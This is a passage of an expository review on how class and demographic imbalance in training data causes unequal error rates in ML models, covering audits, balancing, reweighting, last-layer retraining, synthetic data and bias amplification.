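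When some classes are much smaller than others, the best solution uses less of the limited room to separate them, because doing so lowers the average loss only a little. The arrows of the small classes move closer together. Above a certain ratio of class sizes, they merge, and the network gives all the small classes the same score. Fang and colleagues call this "minority collapse". They predicted it from the simplified model and then checked it on a real network trained on ten classes of small photographs, seven with 5,000 images each and three with fewer. As the imbalance increased, the arrows for the three small classes converged and merged at almost exactly the predicted ratio.

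Collapse requires at least two small classes, so it cannot occur in a model that only separates benign lesions from malignant ones. It could matter for a model that distinguishes dozens of skin diseases. If the rare diseases mainly affect one group of people, that group would get most of the resulting errors, but Fang and colleagues did not test this.

### Why a perfect fit can hide a shortcut

The training set with only a correlation creates a different problem. If sex is easy to see in the images, a network can quickly learn to predict illness from sex, which gets 900 of the 1,000 patients right but the 50 healthy men and 50 ill women wrong. Sex is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no reliable connection with it elsewhere.

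As the loss on the other 900 patients shrinks, these 100 make up a growing share of the total loss. The network can classify them correctly by learning the real signs of the disease or by memorising the 100 images, down to a scratch on the film or an odd shadow. A large network has more than enough weights to memorise them. Either way, it reaches 100% accuracy on the training set for every combination of sex and diagnosis.

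The difference appears with new patients, for whom memorised details no longer help. A network that relied on those details now predicts from sex instead, so it will tend to miss the disease in women and report it in healthy men. An ordinary test set can hide much of this, because it usually has the same correlation as the training set. If rare combinations make up 10% of the test set, a network that gets half of them right and all the common ones right has a test accuracy of 95%.

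Larger networks do not necessarily prevent unequal errors. Francazi and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Sagawa and others that networks with more weights than they needed to fit the training data performed better overall but worse on minority groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models that connect images with text. On ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, larger models usually did better, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and performance. The correlation was 0.48 on a test with one misleading attribute and only 0.05 on a test with several. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was more consistently related to the size and quality of the training data than to model size. However, the models differ in many ways at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of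 the data.

Researchers can test for a shortcut by deliberately changing the correlation. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* did this with photoacoustic tomography, which uses light and sound to image tissue. The researchers trained disease classifiers on data with sex-specific ratios of 1, 2 and 5, and on data in which every ill person was male. They then tested each classifier on all four distributions. A classifier that relies on sex, rather than only on signs of disease, should do worse when the ratio changes. The test pool had only 40 entries, which is enough to expose a strong shortcut but not to measure a small gap precisely.

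### An audit of face classifiers

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ without examining their inner workings. Existing test sets were unsuitable for comparing skin types because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, compared with 4.4% and 7.4% of the older ones.

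These were the error rates:

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have caused the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and of good quality and showed people of many skin types. The three systems still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women there, and none of the lighter-skinned women. The South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so image quality can't explain most of the gap.

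That leaves the training data as an obvious possible cause, but the companies did not disclose their data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, though they could not check this.

Face++ misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women but almost no darker-skinned men, as one would expect if it labelled darker faces "male" too often. A skewed training set could cause this, but so could a badly placed decision threshold. Each company had chosen its own threshold, and customers could not change it. The audit showed that the gap existed and ruled out one explanation, but finding the cause would have required retraining the systems.

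### An experiment with chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and hernia, in chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and varied the share of training images that came from women, testing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

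They kept the number of images for each disease the same for men and women, so that neither class imbalance nor a correlation between sex and disease could explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits, and confirmed the pattern with two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

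Networks trained only on images of men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on images of women, and the reverse held for men. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex across all diseases was significantly lower than after balanced training. But Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference between a balanced training set and one made up entirely of the sex being tested. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore did not detectably reduce performance on women, which suggests that much of what a network learns from one sex also applies to the other.

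The researchers changed the sex ratio while holding the disease counts fixed, so the experiment shows that group imbalance can cause a gap, which the audit of face classifiers could not show. It does not show how much of the gap in a typical X-ray model comes from imbalance. Women supplied 43.5% of the images in the original collection and about 40% in the second, much closer to half than the 25% at which the researchers reported a significant loss. Because the total was held constant, fewer images of women also meant more images of men, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a group's share from that of its number of examples.

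### Sex and age in skin lesion data

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs of skin lesions in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), varying age as well as sex. They built seven training sets, ranging from all male to all female. Each set had about 3,500 images, with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions. They trained on five random versions of each set and tested on balanced data.

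When at least 75% of the training images were of men, the ordinary network did better on men. With 50%, 75% or 95% women, it did about equally well on both sexes, and it did better on women only when the training set contained no men. Imbalance clearly mattered, but the proportion of men and women cannot explain this pattern by itself, since a 95% majority helped men but not women.

For age, by contrast, the network did best on the youngest patients with all three training sets, even when they were the smallest group. In one set, 35% of the patients were 50 or younger and 5% were over 80. Another reversed these proportions, and the third had equal numbers in five age bands. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin. If so, the gap comes from noise in the photographs, and adding more photographs of older people would not remove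 it. The comparison is flawed because the set with mostly older patients had only 2,348 training images, while the set with mostly younger ones had 4,740. The team also ran no significance tests, saying it had too few runs.

In two studies that Raumanns and colleagues cite, the effect of imbalance looks less predictable. Sies and others tested a commercial skin cancer network trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men, and found no significant gap between the sexes. Klingenberg and others trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease from equal numbers of men's and women's brain scans, and it still did markedly better for women. A small share of a very large dataset may contain enough examples for a network to learn from, but not always, since the underrepresented sex in the chest X-ray experiment had thousands of images and still fared worse.

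As with age, bias by skin tone can persist when the training data are balanced. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) reports that this can happen in lesion classifiers trained on equal numbers from each skin type group. Balance did help in deepfake detection, however. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compared two training sets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos of people talking, matched in the number of different people and in the programs that produced the fakes. One set was demographically balanced, while the other was 65.3% male and had more than three times as many White people as Black people. The detectors trained on the balanced set were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups. Since the sets were the same size, the improvement cannot have come from extra data.

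Imbalance can also affect a model after training. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, gave vision-language models a few solved cases in the prompt before asking for a diagnosis, and varied which groups the cases came from. The models learned each group's disease rate from these examples. The models' performance also differed between groups in ways that the disease rates did not explain.

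### Pretraining data

Modern models usually learn first from a huge general collection of text or images, a stage called pretraining. Retraining such a model to test one change in the data takes so much computing that controlled experiments are rare. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran one with small language models, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor instead of more than 500. Words for males made up 2.07% of the training text and words for females 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the text about 59% longer. As a control, they trained another model on text with the same number of randomly chosen sentences repeated.

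The experiment measured how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. Training on copies of sentences with the gender reversed clearly reduced this preference, while training on repeated sentences reduced it only slightly. In the original training run, the bias appeared early and then levelled off, whereas the model's command of language improved more gradually. The experiment doesn't show which kind of imbalance was responsible, because reversing "he is an engineer" both adds a mention of a woman and weakens the correlation between engineers and men. A preference for stereotypes also doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes more errors for one group.

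Most of the evidence for vision-language models is correlational. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million pictures of people in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. About 42% showed men and 35% showed women. The share of people labeled Middle Eastern was about three times as high among images with crime-related captions as in the whole collection, while the share labeled White was 22% lower.

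The team then took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often each word's images showed women. They compared this with how strongly CLIP, a model trained on the collection, associated the word with women. A straight line through the results explained 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on the test images. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the figure was about 64%.

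The 60–70% figure describes how well the data predict which words lean more towards women than others, not how much of the bias the data cause. If a model shifted every word towards men by the same amount, the line would fit just as well. Girrbach and colleagues also did not train a new model on rebalanced data, and the Stable Diffusion models had learned from a related but larger collection.

Speech translation models follow imbalances in their training data less closely. Translating "I am a teacher" into a language with masculine and feminine nouns requires a choice of gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared models' choices for each word with how often its masculine and feminine forms appeared in the training data, and found that none of the models it tested followed those frequencies closely. Counting how often a group appears with a word can therefore miss what a model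 has learned.

Enlarging a training dataset without deliberately changing its mix of examples may do little for the groups a model serves badly. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion examples, and tested them on photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes. When trained on 1 billion examples, the largest model recognised 32.3% of the objects from the poorest homes and 64.5% from the richest. When trained on 100 billion, it recognised 34.1% and 66.1%.

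## When does balancing the data remove the gap, and when does it fail?

Balancing is a common remedy for the imbalances described above. It changes how much each kind of example counts in training. Suppose a training set describes 1,000 patients, and 40% of the men in it are ill but only 10% of the women:

| | Men, ill | Men, healthy | Women, ill | Women, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | 240 | 360 | 40 | 360 |
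| After subsampling | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After oversampling | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Joint-balancing weight | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Patients × weight | 168 | 432 | 112 | 288 |

Subsampling discards patients at random until all four cells are the size of the smallest, which here leaves 160 people. Oversampling repeats patients until all the cells are the size of the largest, so each ill woman appears about nine times. Loss reweighting keeps one copy of each patient and multiplies that patient's loss by a weight. Giving an ill woman nine times the weight of a healthy one has the same effect, on average, as repeating her nine times.

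Joint balancing makes label and group statistically independent. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define it by the weight

$$w(y,z) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Y=y,\,Z=z)}$$

where $Y$ is the label and $Z$ the group. In the example, 28% of patients are ill, 40% are women and 4% are ill women, so an ill woman gets a weight of 0.28 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 2.8. After weighting, 28% of each sex is ill. Balancing only the classes, or only the groups, would leave sex and diagnosis linked.

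These methods also change the disease rates that the model learns. With equal cells, half the patients in the training data are ill. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on oversampled rare outcomes overestimate their risk. Joint balancing preserves the overall rate of 28%, but it changes the rates from 40% for men and 10% for women to 28% for both. That is the right correction if the difference comes only from how the hospital collected its records. If men really get the disease more often, the model will tend to underestimate their risk and overestimate women's.

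### The case for simple balancing

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) compares balancing with more complicated methods on four standard benchmarks. In each, a misleading attribute is correlated with the label. Waterbirds shows water birds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The other two are CivilComments, where the task is to spot toxic comments, and MultiNLI, where it is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Each combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, counts as a group.

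Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 73.5% for standard training. Group DRO, which repeatedly shifts weight to the groups with the highest loss, reached 80.5%, but most of its lead came from MultiNLI. Each pass through the data took 39 minutes with Group DRO and 5 with subsampling. On CelebA, subsampling left 5,548 training images, about 3% of the collection. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 79.7% to 85.6%, although repeated runs typically varied by 2 to 4 points.

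Throwing away 97% of the data can, surprisingly, reduce error on the worst-performing group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a mathematical explanation for classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The most extreme examples determine this boundary, and when extreme values are fairly common, a large group contains more of them than a small one. Cutting the groups to equal size removes the large group's advantage.

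### Why loss weights can stop working

Weighting some patients more heavily matters most when a model is too simple to classify every patient correctly, because training then favours accuracy on the patients with large weights. A deep network can often classify every training example correctly, and in that case the weights have little effect.

For a correctly classified example, let the margin $m$ measure how far the network's raw score lies on the right side of the boundary. When $m$ is large, the usual loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by 9 gives

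$$9\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln 9)} \approx e^{-(m-2.2)}$$

A ninefold weight therefore has the same effect as making the margin 2.2 smaller. Training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the network's internal weights, which increases all the margins. A shift of 2.2 is large when margins are around 3 but has hardly any effect once they are around 300. The same argument applies to duplicating an example.

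Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to classify photographs of cats and dogs, with class weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in either direction. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights then agreed on about as many images as networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting values. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of why the effect fades.

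Stopping training early preserves the effect of importance weights. Engineers often stop early anyway. They typically train the language model BERT on a new task for 3 or 4 epochs, whereas the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. Penalising large internal weights (L2 regularisation) also restores some of the effect, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, helped too, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. Importance weights are therefore awkward to use, since *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that how much of their effect returns depends on settings unrelated to them.

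Subsampling does not have this problem, because it changes which examples the network trains on. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and loss weights did not shift them back. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on an artificial version of Waterbirds. Oversampling to equal groups left worst-group accuracy roughly unchanged at 37%, while subsampling raised it from 38% to 84%. The subsampling figures contain an error, however, because the reported average across groups is 78%, and an average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

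### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with a 95% correlation between bird and background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

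Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep all the earlier layers, discard the last one and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. These were the results:

| Benchmark | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, standard training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
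| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because most examples do fit the correlation, so a model that ignores it gives up some correct answers.

Other researchers had found that retraining the last layer sometimes helps even on unbalanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suspected that this was because the features of each class collapse to a single point on the training data but not on fresh data. They found no such collapse within the usual training time. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the initial training data and the retraining data. Retraining helped noticeably only when the retraining data were better balanced than the initial training data, so the benefit comes mainly from the balance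 rather than the retraining itself.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, a new last layer could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but still leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

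### What causes what

Schrouff and colleagues asked when joint balancing can be expected to work. They used causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Each graph contains the label, an attribute that should not affect the prediction, the parts of the input and any hidden causes. They built four tasks to match four graphs and tested the models on data without the misleading link:

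| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise | Unbalanced | 72% | 38% |
| Digits with coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Reviews with marked words | Classes balanced | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews with marked words | Jointly balanced | 58% | 40% |
| Digits with a second hidden factor | Jointly balanced | 65% | 56% |
| Digits with entangled features | Jointly balanced | 67% | 0% |

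In the digit task, a network decides whether a handwritten digit is smaller or larger than 5. The researchers replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise and linked the colour to the label. The label determines the digit's shape and the attribute determines only the colour, so joint balancing breaks the link between them without disturbing anything else. Before balancing, a second classifier could predict the colour almost perfectly from the network's internal features, but afterwards it did no better than chance.

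With reviews, the causal direction is reversed, because the text of an Amazon review influences whether readers find it helpful. The researchers changed words such as "the" to "thexxxx" or "theyyyy" and linked these marks to the helpfulness rating. When each model was tested on data like its own training set, the jointly balanced model was 57% accurate and the model trained with only the classes balanced was 66% accurate. That comparison exaggerates how much joint balancing reduces accuracy, because the marks still helped the class-balanced model on its test data. When both models were tested on the same data without the link, the jointly balanced model did slightly better overall and much better on the worst group, although its 40% accuracy on that group was still worse than guessing.

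Balancing can also create a link between the mark and the quality of the text. Suppose there are 50 good and 50 bad reviews with each mark, so quality and mark are unrelated. Readers rate 45 good and 25 bad reviews with the first mark as helpful, compared with 25 good and 5 bad reviews with the second. Joint balancing gives a weight of about 1.67 to unhelpful reviews with the first mark and helpful reviews with the second, and about 0.71 to the rest. After weighting, the ratings no longer depend on the mark, but about 40% of the reviews with the first mark are good, compared with about 60% of those with the second.

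For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend leaving the data unbalanced and adding a penalty to the loss when predictions depend on the mark. Adding the penalty to balanced data works less well, because the mark then carries information about quality and the penalty makes the model discard some of the information needed for the prediction.

In the other two tasks, balancing left features in the data that still predicted the label. In one, each digit image also had a green cross in the top left or top right corner, linked to both the label and the colour. The researchers balanced only label and colour, so the cross remained a shortcut. In the other, entangled task, the noise took one colour if label and attribute were both 0, and a second colour in every other case. Balancing made label and attribute independent, but the first colour still appeared only when the label was 0. A penalty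 on dependence between prediction and attribute, among examples with the same label, greatly improved worst-group accuracy in the entangled task but reduced it to chance level in the task with the cross.

Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing is enough under two conditions. First, among examples with the same label, the features that genuinely indicate the label must not vary with the attribute. Second, once the attribute is known, the rest of the input must be unrelated to the label and to those features. The network also has to learn to separate those features from the rest of the input, which balancing can't guarantee.

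The causal graph behind real photographs is seldom known. On CelebA, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, and starting from a network already trained on general images raised it to 73%, but a large gap remained. Adding the penalty to unbalanced training lowered worst-group accuracy to 15%, much as in the task with the cross, so the researchers suspect that they left another attribute unbalanced.

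### Attributes that nobody labelled

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had already encountered this problem with photographs of everyday scenes. They trained networks to recognise objects in one collection, COCO, and activities in another, imSitu. They then trained a second network, the "attacker", to guess from these outputs whether the picture showed a man or a woman. Random guesses would be right half the time. To measure how much the task itself reveals about gender, they trained another attacker on the true labels, with enough random errors added to match the first network's accuracy.

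| Collection | Balanced? | Attacker given true labels with errors | Attacker given network outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | No | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO | Yes | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu | No | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu | Yes | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

In the balanced sets, every object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. Gender was harder to predict from the networks' outputs than before, but it was still easier to predict from the outputs than from the labels, and that difference did not shrink. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks use unlabelled features of the images. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, a network may associate them with cooking. Because children also appear more often with women across the collection, the network will then predict cooking too often for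 women, even if the cooking pictures show equal numbers of men and women.

The experiment measures how much the outputs reveal about gender, not the gap in error rates. Balancing also cut COCO from 22,826 training images to 6,156, and the networks became less accurate. Wang and colleagues got better results by training the network against an attacker that tries to predict gender. This reduced the excess by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

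Labelling more attributes and balancing the data for them can have mixed results. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models that match images with text, using up to a billion pairs each for the main experiments. They balanced the data for gender and occupation, and in some versions also for related things such as computers and briefcases. The additional balancing reduced the models' tendency to prefer "man" to "woman" for images that show no sign of either. But it made balancing less effective at reducing links between gender and occupation, probably because the data could not satisfy all the requirements at once.

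Balanced data in the last tenth of training largely corrected the general preference for "man". But links between gender and occupation faded only in proportion to the total time spent on balanced data, so a short final round does little to weaken them.

Balancing also removed many pictures of people, which improved the model's recognition of objects but made it worse at matching photographs with captions. This loss disappeared when the researchers used better-filtered data and a newer model design. They showed this model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the difference between the sexes from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday photographs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing insufficient on its own because differences of this size remain.

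### Collecting or generating the missing examples

Subsampling discards data and oversampling only repeats it, so engineers may prefer to collect new examples for the small groups. They don't necessarily need equal numbers from every group. Pan and colleagues calculated a simple mathematical model's average accuracy over four groups for nearly 118,000 mixes of those groups. The equal mix reached 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 91.8%. In experiments on images and text, many unequal mixes also matched or beat the equal one. Their method calculates which change to the current mix would raise average accuracy fastest, and for some starting points it improved accuracy sooner than moving straight towards balance.

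Adding data from new sources can also fail to help a group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added records from other sources to the training data of intensive care models. Raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably improve the model's performance for that group, and neither did choosing the source with the most records from that group. Patients from a new source may differ from the original patients in ways that outweigh the benefit of more records.

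Alloula and colleagues propose first checking how far apart two groups are in a model's internal features. If the features barely distinguish the groups, changing the groups' proportions in the data should make little difference. When they fine-tuned a large pretrained medical model, balancing the data raised accuracy by 2 percentage points for groups defined by how the image was taken, but hardly at all for demographic groups. They recommend balancing the attributes that the model separates strongly and spending the rest of the budget on more and better data overall.

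Synthetic examples avoid the cost of recruiting patients. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, worked out what they do to an ideal classifier that doesn't see group membership. In the example at the start of this section, 200 artificial records of ill women would bring the disease rate among women up to the men's 40%. For a patient with features $x$, the odds of illness would then rise by a factor of

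$$1 + (\mathrm{OR}-1)\,\omega(x)$$

Here OR is the men's original odds of illness divided by the women's, (240/360) / (40/360) = 6, and $\omega(x)$ is the share of women among ill patients with features $x$. Where that share is half, the odds rise 3.5-fold, so a score of 25% becomes about 54% and crosses a threshold of 50%. The classifier will find more ill women, but it will also refer more healthy people.

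Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap in true positive rates approaches the gap that perfectly balanced real data would give, as the sample grows and the generator becomes more accurate. An accurate generator is hard to train for a small cell, because it has to learn what ill women look like from the same 40 patients. Full balance may not give the best compromise between a small gap and accuracy, so they also propose choosing the number of artificial examples by testing on real ones.

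*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, a July 2026 paper on disease classifiers, found that the effect of adding balanced synthetic images depended heavily on the amount of real data. Adding 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic images to 58,499 real ones raised the score for the worst subgroup from 0.17 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With only 500 real images, the same addition made the classifier worse. The comparison models used no synthetic images, so some of the improvement may come from the larger training set and not from its balance.

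For chest X-rays, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports mixed results from training on synthetic images first. Among groups defined by sex and race or ethnicity, the fairness gap fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on one dataset and stayed at 0.149 on another. In a second set of comparisons, it fell on three datasets and rose from 0.295 to 0.315 on a fourth. The confidence intervals from before and after overlapped in every comparison, so the improvements are uncertain.

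Nearly all these methods need group labels, even when they generate images. For example, *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) assumes that every real training image has a group label. Retraining the last layer needs far fewer labels, because only the small balanced set must have them. Idrissi and colleagues found that labels matter most for choosing between trained models. When they chose by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

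If no group labels are available for training, engineers can still balance the classes. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, resampling the classes raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%, but subsampling them lowered it to 69.6%. Engineers can also give more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. Hill and colleagues conclude that this works mainly because many of those examples come from the small groups, so the method balances the groups without identifying them.

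## When does a model widen a gap beyond what its data explain?

Some models show a larger disparity than their training data would suggest. Researchers call this bias amplification, but they use the term in two senses. It can mean that a group and a label are more strongly linked in the model's predictions than in the data. It can also mean that the gap in errors between groups is larger when one model is used for all groups than when each group has its own.

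### A stronger link than in the data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, defined the first kind using the imSitu and COCO photographs. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, they calculated the share

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of pictures that show someone of gender $g$ doing $o$. Amplification is the rise in this share from the training labels to the predictions on new pictures, for whichever gender was already in the majority. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the predictions, so the amplification for cooking was 17 points. The average was 5.0 points for the activities in imSitu and 3.6 for the objects in COCO. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

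The mechanism can be the same as with the cats and dogs. If a picture leaves the cook's gender unclear, the most accurate guess is always "woman". If half of the cooking pictures were unclear, guessing this way would alone raise women's share of the predicted cooks from 67% to about 84%.

Zhao and colleagues added constraints to keep each predicted share within 5 percentage points of the training share. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that met the constraints perfectly would still be about as skewed as its training data.

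*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring, connects this kind of amplification to errors. It compares students who are learning English with other students. A group's predicted rate of high scores is its true rate, plus the share of the group that wrongly gets a high score (FP), minus the share that wrongly misses one (FN). The gap between the groups therefore grows by

$$(FP_{\text{others}} - FP_{\text{learners}}) + (FN_{\text{learners}} - FN_{\text{others}})$$

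Suppose 40% of the others and 20% of the learners deserve a high score. The model wrongly gives one to 6% of the others and 2% of the learners, and wrongly withholds one from 2% of the others and 6% of the learners. The predicted rates are then 44% and 16%, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 28. Yet the model makes errors on 8% of each group, so comparing only accuracy would show no bias.

Models can also weaken a link. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared ten generative models with three real-world datasets, measuring 27 effects for each model. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were stronger than in the real data, and the rest were weaker or reversed.

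### A larger gap than with separate models

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, proposed the second definition, and Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, gave its parts the names used here. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be models trained on each group alone, $f$ a model trained on both, and $R_s$ the average error on group $s$ over repeated training runs. Then

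$$\mathrm{EDD} = |R_2(f_2) - R_1(f_1)|, \qquad \mathrm{ODD} = |R_2(f) - R_1(f)|, \qquad \mathrm{ADD} = \frac{\mathrm{ODD}}{\mathrm{EDD}}$$

EDD is the expected difficulty disparity, ODD is the observed one, and ADD is the amplification. An ADD above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap. For example:

| | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 10% | 12% | EDD = 2 points |
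| Shared model | 9% | 15% | ODD = 6 points |

Here ADD is 6/2 = 3. Sharing helped group 1 by one point and hurt group 2 by three.

The ratio can mislead unless the error rates are reported with it. If the shared model had errors of 20% and 21%, ADD would be only 0.5, even though both groups would be much worse off. When EDD is close to zero, even a trivial gap in the shared model gives a huge ADD. EDD includes any difference in irreducible error, but it also depends on how hard each group is for this kind of model to predict, so it does not measure the data alone.

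### Easy groups and hard groups

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Bell and Sagun suspected that a network shared by two groups will favour the simpler one at the other's expense, even when the groups are the same size.

They tested this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Their network could easily tell flowers from aquatic mammals, but had trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They merged the two problems into one task, with flowers and medium-sized mammals as the first class and aquatic mammals and carnivores as the second. The easy pair formed one group and the hard pair formed the other. Both groups had the same number of pictures, and knowing a picture's group did not help predict its class.

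ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, eventually classified every training picture correctly in both groups, but it took longer on the hard one. On new pictures, its accuracy for the hard group stayed below that of a network trained on the hard group alone. Across 30 such tasks, its amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12, compared with 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. But the simpler networks had poor accuracy overall, so their low factors may only mean that they did badly on both groups.

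Bell and Sagun then widened ResNet-18, which lowered the factor almost to 1. The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had almost no effect. A penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input lowered the factor below 1.

They also trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces, with the same number of faces and the same age distribution in each racial category. The shared network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another category, the gap was larger than predicted from separate training. For faces labelled White, the disparities were smaller than predicted. Adding faces labelled Black until that category was about 1.6 times the size of each of the others narrowed the gaps. Showing the network the existing faces in that category twice as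 often helped less.

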